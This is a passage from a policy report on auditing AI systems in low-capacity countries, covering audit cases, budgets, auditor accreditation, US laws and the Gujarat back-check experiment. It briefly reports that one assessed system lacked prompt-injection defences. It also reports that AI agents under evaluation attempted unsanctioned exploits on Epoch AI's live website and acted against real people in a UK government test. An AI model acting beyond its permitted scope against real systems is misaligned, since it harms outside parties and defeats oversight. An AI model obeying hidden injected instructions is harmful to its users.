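The model predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for others even though the developers had removed Indigenous status from it. A difference like this does not prove error, because separations may occur more often in some groups than in others. To check for error, an auditor has to compare the model's errors in each group, which requires keeping the group label for testing even if the model never uses it.

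### Robot Laura

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit it and says the developer took part voluntarily.

The IDB's full report, *Robô Laura* (2021), shows that a useful audit may need little data. The developer supplied 2,874 patient records from one hospital. Each record included the patient's sex, age and ward, the system's score, the cut-off, the resulting prediction and whether the patient died. The auditors did not need the model's weights for their statistical analysis. They also interviewed developers and clinical staff and reviewed how the company protected patients' data.

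The auditors found that the system predicted death far more often than it occurred: for 31.2 percent of men, of whom 17.4 percent died, and for 26.2 percent of women, of whom 12.3 percent died. This looks like a deliberate choice to accept false alarms to miss few patients, and the system missed only 5 to 6 percent of deaths. The auditors then divided each group's rate by that of a reference group, with a target range of 0.8 to 1.25, and patients aged 18 to 39 stood out.

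| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 217 | 143 |
| Deaths | 12 | 20 |
| Alarms | 28 | 28 |
| Alarms that were right | 11 (39.3%) | 19 (67.9%) |
| Deaths missed | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (5.0%) |
| False alarms among survivors | 17 of 205 (8.3%) | 9 of 123 (7.3%) |

The report has too few cases to support a firm conclusion that the system underestimates risk for women in this age group, yet it recommends warning hospital staff about this. The women's miss rate was 1.43 times that of the reference group, men aged 60 and over, which puts it outside the band, but that rate is based on one missed death in twelve. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 38 percent.

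The lower share of correct alarms for women indicates that a larger share of their alarms were false, not that more danger was missed. Most of the gap exists because fewer of the young women died. Among survivors, the false-alarm rates for women and men were nearly the same.

To estimate a miss rate of around 8 percent to within 5 percentage points, an auditor would need about 110 deaths. At the hospital's death rate, that means records of roughly 2,000 women in this age group. Ten hospitals of similar size could supply these records in a year. The audit was worth doing because it showed what to investigate next and what data that would require. A regulator with a minimum-case rule would have recorded "inconclusive" and requested those records.

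The result also cannot be applied to the other 39 sites, because the developer retrains the model for hospitals with enough past data and each hospital's doctors agree on their own cut-off. The audit covered only sex and age, under a scope agreed with the IDB, and the pandemic limited the fieldwork.

### Tests that fit the country

Auditors of language models often use ready-made tests from abroad, though neither of these audits did. The standard English test omits caste, which fits a wider pattern. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) reports that most studies of bias in these models concentrate on race and gender. IndiBias, a test in English and Hindi, adds caste and region. Its developers ran it on ten models and found measurable stereotypes about caste and religion, according to *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026).

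Language causes a similar gap, because good test sets are scarce or do not exist for most African languages and for many regional varieties of Spanish, Portuguese and Asian languages. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also list three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India, all of which found that the systems performed much worse on Indian faces or voices than on Western tests.

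Translating existing safety tests is not enough, because insults, stereotypes and coded words differ between countries. Tattle, an Indian civil society group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities to adapt tests on hate speech and sex-related crimes. According to Dias, they reworked old prompts and wrote new ones, more than 1,000 in all, and people reviewed every one. A regulator can reuse such work where it exists. For example, *IndiCASA* (2025) offers a test for Indian biases, including caste bias, that also works on closed models.

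The local work for the lender's system doesn't require a question set, but the auditor has to know which groups to compare, and the loan files may not record caste or first language. A survey of a sample of applicants could supply this information if data protection law allows it. Large-scale comparisons are possible when records include such details. In India, the research group LibTech analysed tens of millions of wage payments under a rural employment programme and broke down delays and rejections by caste.

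### What testing costs

Computing costs vary widely with the test. Stanford's HELM project ran 30 language models through 42 scenarios. It paid US$38,001 for access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time for the open ones. According to Dias, renting such processors from one cloud provider costs US$500 to US$64,000 a month.

Tests of a single model can be much cheaper. *CFAgentBench* (2026) reports that one run of forty construction-finance tasks, each repeated five times, costs US$0.78 to US$2.98 for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and about US$12 to US$57 for Anthropic's Claude models. Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a common programming test costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass of a harder test costs more than US$2,200 on the most expensive model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds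 that the overall cost of testing has been rising even as the price of running a given model falls.

Computing costs almost nothing in an audit of a credit-scoring model or a hospital alarm, because an ordinary laptop can process a few thousand records. The money goes to people who can obtain the data, understand it and defend the result.

### Light assessments

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and GIZ, the German government's development agency, carried out thirteen short assessments of AI systems in Africa and Asia. The systems included landslide detection in Rwanda, crop mapping in India and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. *Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method.

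The assessors first read the project's documents and hold brief interviews. They then hold a scoping call of 30 to 45 minutes to pick the main concerns. About two weeks later, the project team, outside experts and, ideally, users discuss 10 to 12 prepared questions for 90 to 120 minutes. The assessors write a report of three to five pages, which should name a responsible person and a deadline for each fix, and they check progress later.

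Assessors of a project that estimates coffee yields from farmers' photographs warned that the data might under-represent women and that details such as farm size and location could identify individual farmers. Both problems are cheap to fix early. An assessment of a farming-advice system used in Kenya and India found no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system reads.

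Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the assessments found material risks in every system. This is limited evidence of serious faults, because a two-hour discussion among experts will nearly always produce a list of risks, even for a system without a serious fault. The method also relies on teams that want to cooperate. Martín Zamorano and colleagues state that the method is not an audit. A regulator can best use it to decide where an audit is worth the money.

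### Dividing US$600,000

Suppose a regulator has 200 systems on its list and US$600,000 a year for outside examinations, separate from staff salaries. The budget, unit costs and numbers of systems are assumptions.

| Examination | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light assessments | 20 | US$7,500 | US$150,000 |
| Full audits | 6 | US$50,000 | US$300,000 |
| Re-checks | 10 | US$15,000 | US$150,000 |

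The 16 top-ranked systems and four chosen by lot from the rest receive light assessments. The regulator then picks six of these 20 for full audits, which include any local adaptation of the tests. Six of the ten re-checks repeat the main measurement on the fully audited systems after the company has made changes. In the other four re-checks, a different auditor repeats part of the original work.

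The whole budget would cover either 12 full audits, with nothing left to check whether companies fixed the faults, or 80 light assessments, which would give the regulator few measurements to rely on if a company disputed the findings. A single AAL-1 audit of a frontier developer would take between half and all of the money. The regulator will usually do better to use other authorities' assessments of general-purpose models and spend its own budget on local systems that nobody else will examine.

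The US$150,000 for light assessments could instead buy three more full audits. Suppose that 40 percent of the candidate systems have a serious fault and that a full audit always finds it. Nine audits without screening would then find 3.6 faults on average. Six audits after screening would match that only if at least 60 percent of the chosen systems were faulty. To justify its cost, screening therefore has to raise the share of audits that find a fault by at least half, leaving aside any faults that companies fix after the light assessment alone.

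Light assessments may not identify the systems that most need a full audit if companies with something to hide give convincing answers. The regulator should treat a refusal to share records as a reason for a full audit, and use one of its six full audits each year on a system that did well in its light assessment. If these audits find faults about as often as the others do, the screening isn't working, and the money spent on it should go to full audits instead.

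The re-checks are most worth protecting, though they are the easiest part to cut, because without them the regulator may not learn whether companies fixed the problems an audit found. Eticas, for example, does not know whether anyone acted on its recommendations for the child-welfare model. Repeating a measurement costs much less than the first audit, since the auditor already has the method and the code and needs only new records. If the first year's re-checks show that companies reliably fix what auditors find, the regulator can re-check a random half of the systems and spend most of the savings on another full audit.

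## Building a pool of competent auditors

A regulator that can afford six full audits a year may still find nobody to do them. Eticas found fewer than twenty published audits across the Global South in ten years, while the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that those firms employed more than 12,500 people and that 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance.

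These figures compare firms with published audits, so their ratio means little. Many of the 524 probably sell software or advice, and some audits in poorer countries never become public. Eticas completed three in Latin America, but its clients released only one. The gap is still real, since Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a deployed system anywhere in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Experience is limited in rich countries too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 survey of the field in which only 37 percent of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

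Eticas argues that auditing capacity follows funded demand, and that almost nobody in these regions has to pay for an audit. Brazil's national AI plan commits about US$4.25 billion through 2028, but only about US$21 million of that, less than half of one percent, goes to oversight and governance. Eticas sells audits and would gain from more demand, but California's experience supports its argument. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several AI bills that lost their audit requirements on the way through the legislature. In a letter against one proposal, industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". If legislators wait for more auditors before requiring audits, auditors will not get the paying clients they need to enter the field.

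One small country can't create enough demand alone. If a day of an auditor's time costs US$750 with overheads and a full-time auditor works 200 days a year (both assumed), the US$600,000 budget buys 800 days, or four full-time auditors. The regulator needs at least two firms because some re-checks have to go to a different auditor, so each firm would have enough work for only two people.

Regulators can start with university groups that already know the local data and the officials who hold it. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the method behind a system that predicted adolescent pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and found that the system's training data was contaminated. GobLab, at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has worked with public bodies since 2021 to assess bias and transparency in more than a dozen of their models.

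### Defining competence

Competence is easier to judge against a particular job than against a list of degrees. The lender's auditor has to obtain the loan files, notice that refused applicants have no repayment history, compare regions fairly, know what the lending law forbids, and write a report that would survive an appeal. Few people can do all of this. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), a new law on AI auditors, requires that the people assigned to an audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. Under such a rule, a statistician, a former loan officer and a lawyer could qualify together even if none would alone.

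Training certificates mostly show that somebody attended a course. The regulator will learn more by giving candidates several files of old loan records with planted faults and seeing which faults they find. One file should have no faults, to expose auditors who report problems whatever the data shows. Testing laboratories already take similar proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their answers. A statistician could build such an exercise in a few weeks, and neighbouring countries could reuse it.

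A regulator should approve auditors for specific types of system, such as credit scoring or hospital alarms, because skill in one area may not carry over to another. It should be wary of an auditor who claims to be competent in "AI" generally. For some systems the audit methods themselves are weak, and licensing auditors does not fix that. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, observes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

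The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) provides shared guidance for the most advanced models. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya is a member, so at least one African government can take part in expert discussions of evaluation methods. But most of the systems on a small regulator's list are much simpler than those the network works on.

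### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

In most industries a national accreditation body vets an auditor by reviewing its procedures, interviewing its staff and watching it work. For AI, the only established international accreditation route is for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what those certification bodies must do. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under that standard, a body can't certify a management system it helped design, and the people who carry out an audit can't decide on the certificate. After a first audit in two stages, the body returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the audit team must understand AI technologies, their risks and how to assess their effects on people, and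 that the body must allow enough time for the scale and complexity of the client's AI work.

A regulator can borrow much of ISO/IEC 42006, especially the separation of auditing from certification decisions and the minimum audit time, which makes it harder to win contracts by promising a two-day audit. But accreditation under the standard covers skill in reviewing management systems. An accredited certifier may never have compared approval rates between two regions, so the regulator would still need its own practical test before sending one to audit the lender.

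The other difficulty is access to accredited certifiers. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, almost all the recognised accreditation bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 are in the Global North, as are the certifiers they have accredited. India's national accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its procedures. In much of Africa and Latin America, a law that accepted only accredited certifiers would send nearly all the work abroad.

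### The laws and bills compared

Several jurisdictions have written rules for AI auditors, but the rules differ widely on who approves auditors and who has to hire them. In this table, a large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over US$500 million in revenue the year before.

| Law or bill | Who approves auditors | Who must be audited | Start date | Status |
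|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No accrediting body named | Large frontier developers, yearly | 1 January 2028 | Law |
| California, AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency registers them | Nobody | 1 January 2029 | Law |
| California, SB 813 | The same agency designates "independent verification organizations" | Nobody | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Law |
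| New York, A. 11636 | A state office would accredit them | Large frontier developers, yearly | Accredited auditors only from 1 January 2029 | Bill |
| Dubai International Financial Centre, Regulation 10 | Commissioner of Data Protection | Users of autonomous systems for high-risk processing of personal data | September 2023 | In force |
| Kenyan and Nigerian AI bills | Nobody until they pass | Nobody until they pass | None | Bills |

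On 6 July 2026, Illinois created demand for auditors when its governor signed the first US state law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer therefore seems to be the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for each later one.

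The auditor reports on whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act and examines its internal controls. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, developers must give the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish and all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. They must also publish a redacted copy of the report. From 2028, regulators in any country will be able to read these redacted copies for free.

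California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors but doesn't create demand for audits. Auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that a company uses to comply with state AI law. To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, the laws it audits against and its standard procedures. The agency doesn't have to test auditors' competence, and its website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

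The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) creates a higher tier for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has to consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are free of control by the companies they assess. No company has to hire one of these auditors, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An early draft gave developers a strong incentive to hire one, since a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence.

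The draft of SB 813 defined an audit as a check on whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, but a late change made it a check on internal controls and processes. This matters for anyone thinking of copying the bill, because an auditor could satisfy the final definition without measuring how the system behaves, the same weakness that management certificates have.

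New York's legislature dropped an audit clause from the bill that became the state's law on frontier developers. In July 2026 an assembly member proposed restoring audits. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would require a yearly check of whether each large developer follows its own published safety framework. Until 2029 a developer could choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. The state office would write accreditation rules by July 2028, and from January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the checks.

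This sequence suits a regulator with little capacity better than either the Illinois or the California model. Audits start before an accreditation system exists, so auditors gain experience and the office can see what good work looks like before it sets the requirements. The temporary stage could become permanent if nobody writes the rules, so the law should set a date after which audits by unaccredited auditors no longer count.

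Dubai's scheme is closest to the lender's case because it applies to organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. The Dubai International Financial Centre is a free zone with its own commercial laws. Under its Regulation 10, a company may not use an autonomous system commercially for high-risk processing of personal data unless the Commissioner of Data Protection has set audit and certification requirements for that use and the system meets them. This gives the Commissioner strong control over these uses, but a slow Commissioner could hold up lawful ones. The free zone can also attach the condition to a licence that financial firms want, an advantage few regulators with little capacity have.

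The Kenyan and Nigerian bills do not yet require anyone to undergo an audit, and both parliaments can still choose among these models. Nigeria has a useful precedent in its data protection authority, which licenses private firms to audit how companies handle personal data. Some of those firms could learn to audit a credit-scoring system faster than a new auditing profession could develop.

### Registering, training and removing auditors

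A public register can be a web page. For each auditor, it should list the types of system they are approved to audit, their owners, the date of their last practical test, their past audits and any sanctions. The regulator can then check whether an approved auditor is available for a hospital alarm, and a lender can't hire an unapproved one and present the result as an official audit.

Training works best on real cases. Two trainees could join each of the six full audits, with one of them repeating the main calculation independently. At the end of the year, the regulator would have up to twelve people who have seen an audit from start to finish. To supervise the firms, an official or an experienced auditor can sit in on one audit a year by each firm and read its working papers. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so a regulator can go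 back to an old audit when a system later causes harm.

Regulators need clear grounds and a fair procedure for removing auditors. California's agency can remove an auditor for breaking the law, after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The grounds that the agency must consider under SB 813 for its higher tier are a good checklist: ignoring standards, misrepresentation in reports or applications, conflicts of interest, missing documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence.

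The threat of removal is weak when the pool has only two firms, because removing one would halve the country's auditing capacity and leave no independent firm to check the other. The regulator needs smaller penalties that it can use. It could suspend a firm's approval to audit one type of system, require a second signature on the firm's next three reports, or make the firm repeat a bad audit at its own expense.

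### Rules of conduct

How the regulator selects and pays auditors affects their honesty more than any code of conduct does. A code still helps with conflicts of interest that a contract doesn't cover, and auditors of frontier models have recently argued about what it should contain.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which covers outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want these evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier developers, and refuse any reward that depends on their findings. They also don't want frontier developers to own or govern the evaluating organisations.

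The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for disclosing conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it is full of loopholes. One item covers staff who work for the examined company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. When the evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the recorded answer was "No". AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor.

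Bak-Coleman's examples show that the checklist permits conflicts of interest, but not that any of these evaluations reached a wrong result. The gaps are easy to close. Medical journals and scientific societies routinely ask about past relationships, and the journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. AB 1405 forbids individuals to seek or negotiate a job with the company during an audit, and bars them from auditing work they were materially involved in as employees within the previous 12 months. An earlier version also banned them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but California dropped that rule, so an auditor there can start work for the company within days of finishing the audit.

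A four-year rule would not work where only a dozen people have the skills and most of them have worked for a bank. Bak-Coleman describes a more flexible rule from two American cardiology associations that lets an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, the lender's former employee could explain how the loan files work while somebody else draws the conclusions. The regulator should publish the tie either way, and bring in a foreign auditor if every local auditor has a tie.

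Auditors can also cause harm while testing. In October 2026, AI agents being tested by the evaluation company Trajectory Labs attempted exploits, without permission, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that no private data was accessed. It then proposed three minimum standards for evaluators, which Neely (2026) summarises in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* as informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

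These rules are easy to put in a contract. The auditor lists every outside system that a test could reach and, for each one, gets the owner's agreement or blocks the connection. A named person watches the test and can stop it. Neely mentions that Trajectory Labs, in its own account, described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, so the contract should name a deputy as well. If something goes wrong, the auditor tells the regulator and anyone affected. Most audits on a small regulator's list use stored records and carry little of this risk, but a test of a government chatbot that can file applications could easily file false ones in the real system.

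### Sharing auditors between countries

If one country can support four auditors, ten similar countries can together support forty. A pool that size can include specialists in hospital systems or in a particular language, and it can lose a dishonest firm without running short of auditors. It also spreads the fixed costs. Suppose a register, with its tests and supervision, costs US$100,000 a year. Four auditors would each pay US$25,000, half the price of a full audit, while forty would each pay US$2,500 if the larger register cost no more to run. In practice it would cost somewhat more, but far less than ten times as much.

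The least demanding arrangement is a *regional register*. Each country keeps its own law and approves its own auditors, but all of them use the same practical test and notify each other immediately when they suspend an auditor. Without that notice, a firm suspended in one country could keep auditing in another.

*Joint accreditation* goes further by having a single body approve auditors. The Southern African Development Community Accreditation Service, based in Botswana, already accredits laboratories, inspectors and certification bodies for member states that have no national accreditation body. Adding AI auditors to such a body's work would be quicker than founding a new one, though it would have to hire assessors who understand AI. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as competence, and the member with the most auditors may prefer standards that suit its own firms.

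*Reliance* on foreign audits already works for medical devices, through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the program together, and it moved from pilot to full operation in 2017. A manufacturer hires one private auditing organisation, which checks the manufacturer's quality management against an international standard and the rules of each participating country where it sells. The regulators jointly assess the auditing organisations and can withdraw their recognition. An auditor that finds a very serious problem has to warn the regulators within days.

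Each regulator reads the report and makes its own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts these audits in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem. Canada requires them for all but the lowest-risk class of devices. Other regulators can join as affiliates and use the reports without helping to run the program, which is the most realistic role for a small state.

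Sharing audits would be harder for AI because the device regulators could build on an agreed quality standard, while countries have no common threshold for an unfair credit-scoring system. The five founders were also experienced regulators before they began to share work, whereas a group of ten offices with no auditors would start with no audits to share. The program's auditors examine how a manufacturer is run, not how well a particular device performs in a particular hospital.

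Given that last limit, two auditors could split the work on the lender's system. An auditor in the supplier's home country could establish how the supplier built the model, which data it used and whether applicants' region is one of the inputs. The local auditor would then only need to check that the lender uses the same version and compare the outcomes of real applications at the lender's own cut-off. Before relying on the foreign audit, the regulator should get the full report rather than a summary, the right to question the auditor, and the name of the authority that supervised the work. The Illinois reports will be less useful here because they concern catastrophic risks from frontier models and won't cover discrimination in lending.

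### Public inspectors or private auditors

A state could avoid some of these problems by employing inspectors itself. Inspectors can use legal powers that a contractor lacks, they don't need to please a client, and the state keeps the expertise they gain. At the rates assumed earlier, 200 days of a private auditor's time cost US$150,000, while a civil servant could do the same 200 days for a salary of US$30,000, provided someone with the skills would accept it.

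New York City's reviews of hiring audits showed that public employment does not guarantee careful work, and the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed the same of private contracts. Public evaluators can also have accidents during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

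The evidence from AI is too thin to show whether government or outside auditors find more faults, so the choice depends mostly on whom the state can hire. If it can pay for only two technical posts, they should do the work that a private firm has a reason to do badly: setting the practical test, repeating parts of other people's audits and reading the reports. Private firms and universities can carry out the audits themselves, which need more people for shorter periods. A country with a strong statistics office or central bank may be able to borrow inspectors from it and do more in-house. The lender probably already sends its loan data to one of these institutions.

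### Keeping auditors and admitting local ones

Someone who can audit a credit-scoring system can earn several times a regulator's salary in London, or at the company that built the system. If a regulator trains ten auditors and 30 percent of those remaining leave each year, only three or four will be left after three years. To keep ten, it has to train three new ones every year. At an assumed US$10,000 each, that costs US$30,000, or 5 percent of the audit budget. A regulator can afford this if it plans for it, but if it relies on a single donor-funded course, most of the auditors trained will be gone within a few years.

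Some governments make trainees repay the cost of their training if they leave early. This is hard to enforce against someone who has emigrated, and it may put off good candidates. Keeping the code, test files and working papers in the regulator's office is more useful, because a successor can then pick up where the last auditor stopped. Auditors who move abroad can also stay on the register. An emigrant could, for example, repeat an analysis on anonymised loan records in an evening, and is less likely than a local auditor to depend on the lender being audited for future work.

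Strict credential requirements can shrink the pool of auditors as much as emigration does. If only 37 percent of self-described practitioners have ever taken part in an audit, a rule requiring three previous audits would exclude most of the field, and everybody in a country that has never had an audit. The cost of international accreditation has a similar effect. Even California's AB 1405 favours an established profession, since it treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting standards if they follow their own professional rules. Accountants know how to document evidence and resist pressure from a client, but most have never tested a statistical model.

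Credential requirements often shut out the people who would notice local faults. The Indian social workers and journalists who rewrote tests on hate speech had no auditing credentials, and a foreign firm would have struggled to replace them. A regulator can admit such groups through provisional registration, which lets them work on lower-risk systems or as part of a team until they have passed the practical test and completed two supervised audits. It can also require any foreign auditor to include a local partner with a defined share of the analysis. The contract should name the partner's tasks, because a foreign firm could otherwise hire a local one just to arrange meetings, without helping it develop auditing skills.

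## Appointing, paying and checking auditors

A competent auditor can still write a misleading report. Suppose a lender pays one of the country's two audit firms US$50,000, and the firm finds that northern applicants are approved for loans at 0.78 times the rate of similar applicants elsewhere, below the regulator's minimum of 0.8. The lender may hire the other firm next year if this one reports that result. Matching applicants by income band instead of exact income might raise the ratio to 0.81, and the lender would then probably hire the firm again. The firm doesn't have to invent any data to do this, and its auditors may sincerely come to prefer the second method.

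This conflict of interest exists wherever the audited company picks and pays its auditor, and competition can make it worse. An auditor known for leniency attracts clients, and one that agrees on the result in advance can skip the tests and charge less than its competitors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

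### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution control board of Gujarat, which oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to send the board a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution and reported the readings.

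The old system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about US$480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

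The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four elements:

- *Random assignment:* the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Fixed pay from a central fund:* the auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever the result, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit.
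- *Back-checks:* staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they were not competitors.
- *A bonus for accuracy, from the second year:* the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

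Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 73 percent of these plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors had reported 7 percent above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit.

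Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some auditors still misreported their results. They reported 39 percent of plants as just below the particle limit, while back-checks found only 14 percent there. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining it.

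About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, at plants that averaged 191 against a limit of 30. The estimate excludes plants in a parallel experiment with extra inspections. It also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings.

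Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the board kept its severe penalties mostly for the worst polluters, so they had the most to fear from more honest reports. When the board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70 percent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with under 10 percent when pollution was below 1.5 times the limit.

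The experiment cannot show which element was responsible for the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it. Duflo and colleagues expect the elements to depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked them, and back-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient firm. The study also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. The new system also did not help with plants that filed no report, about 30 percent in a typical year.

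Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at US$1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at US$7,300. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the board adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

### Back-checking an AI audit

Pollution back-checks work because two people who use the same instrument at the same outlet should get similar numbers. No instrument can measure the fairness of a credit-scoring system so directly, and two honest statisticians could get ratios of 0.78 and 0.81 by comparing different groups. The regulator should therefore specify which groups to compare and any exclusions before the audit starts, and require the auditor to hand over the data file and the code. A back-checker who runs the same code on the same file should get exactly the same ratio.

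That doesn't prove that the file is genuine, so the back-checker also needs fresh records from the lender. Suppose the auditor and the back-checker each examine 1,000 northern applicants and 1,000 similar applicants from elsewhere, and half of those from elsewhere get loans. If the auditor honestly reports a ratio of 0.85, the back-checker could get a ratio between about 0.74 and 0.97 by chance alone, so a result of 0.78 would not show that the auditor lied. Matching individual records is a stronger test. If the back-checker looks up 50 applicants from the auditor's file and the lender's archive shows a different decision for ten of them, somebody has changed the data or made a serious mistake.

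The lender must also keep the audited version of the system, because an update between the audit and the back-check could make the results differ. Even the same version of a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the two auditors should repeat each question several times and agree beforehand how much variation to accept.

Random assignment is harder for a small country. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while a country with two firms can only choose at random between them. If the two firms back-check each other, each has a reason to overlook the other's faults. It would be safer to use back-checkers who don't compete for audits, such as university statisticians, central bank staff or a foreign auditor.

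The Gujarat data also suggest a warning sign that takes little work to check. If many audits report ratios between 0.80 and 0.82 and few report 0.78 or 0.79, auditors may be adjusting their results. Six audits a year are too few to reveal this pattern, but neighbouring regulators could pool their figures. Honest reports will still change little unless companies expect a penalty. In the year before the experiment, about 10 percent of the plants in the study had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

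### The Brumadinho dam

The Gujarat auditors were mostly small firms selling cheap reports. A large international company with skilled engineers can face the same pressure. In January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, burst at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable in June and September 2018 although it was below the internationally recognised minimum standard, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização*.

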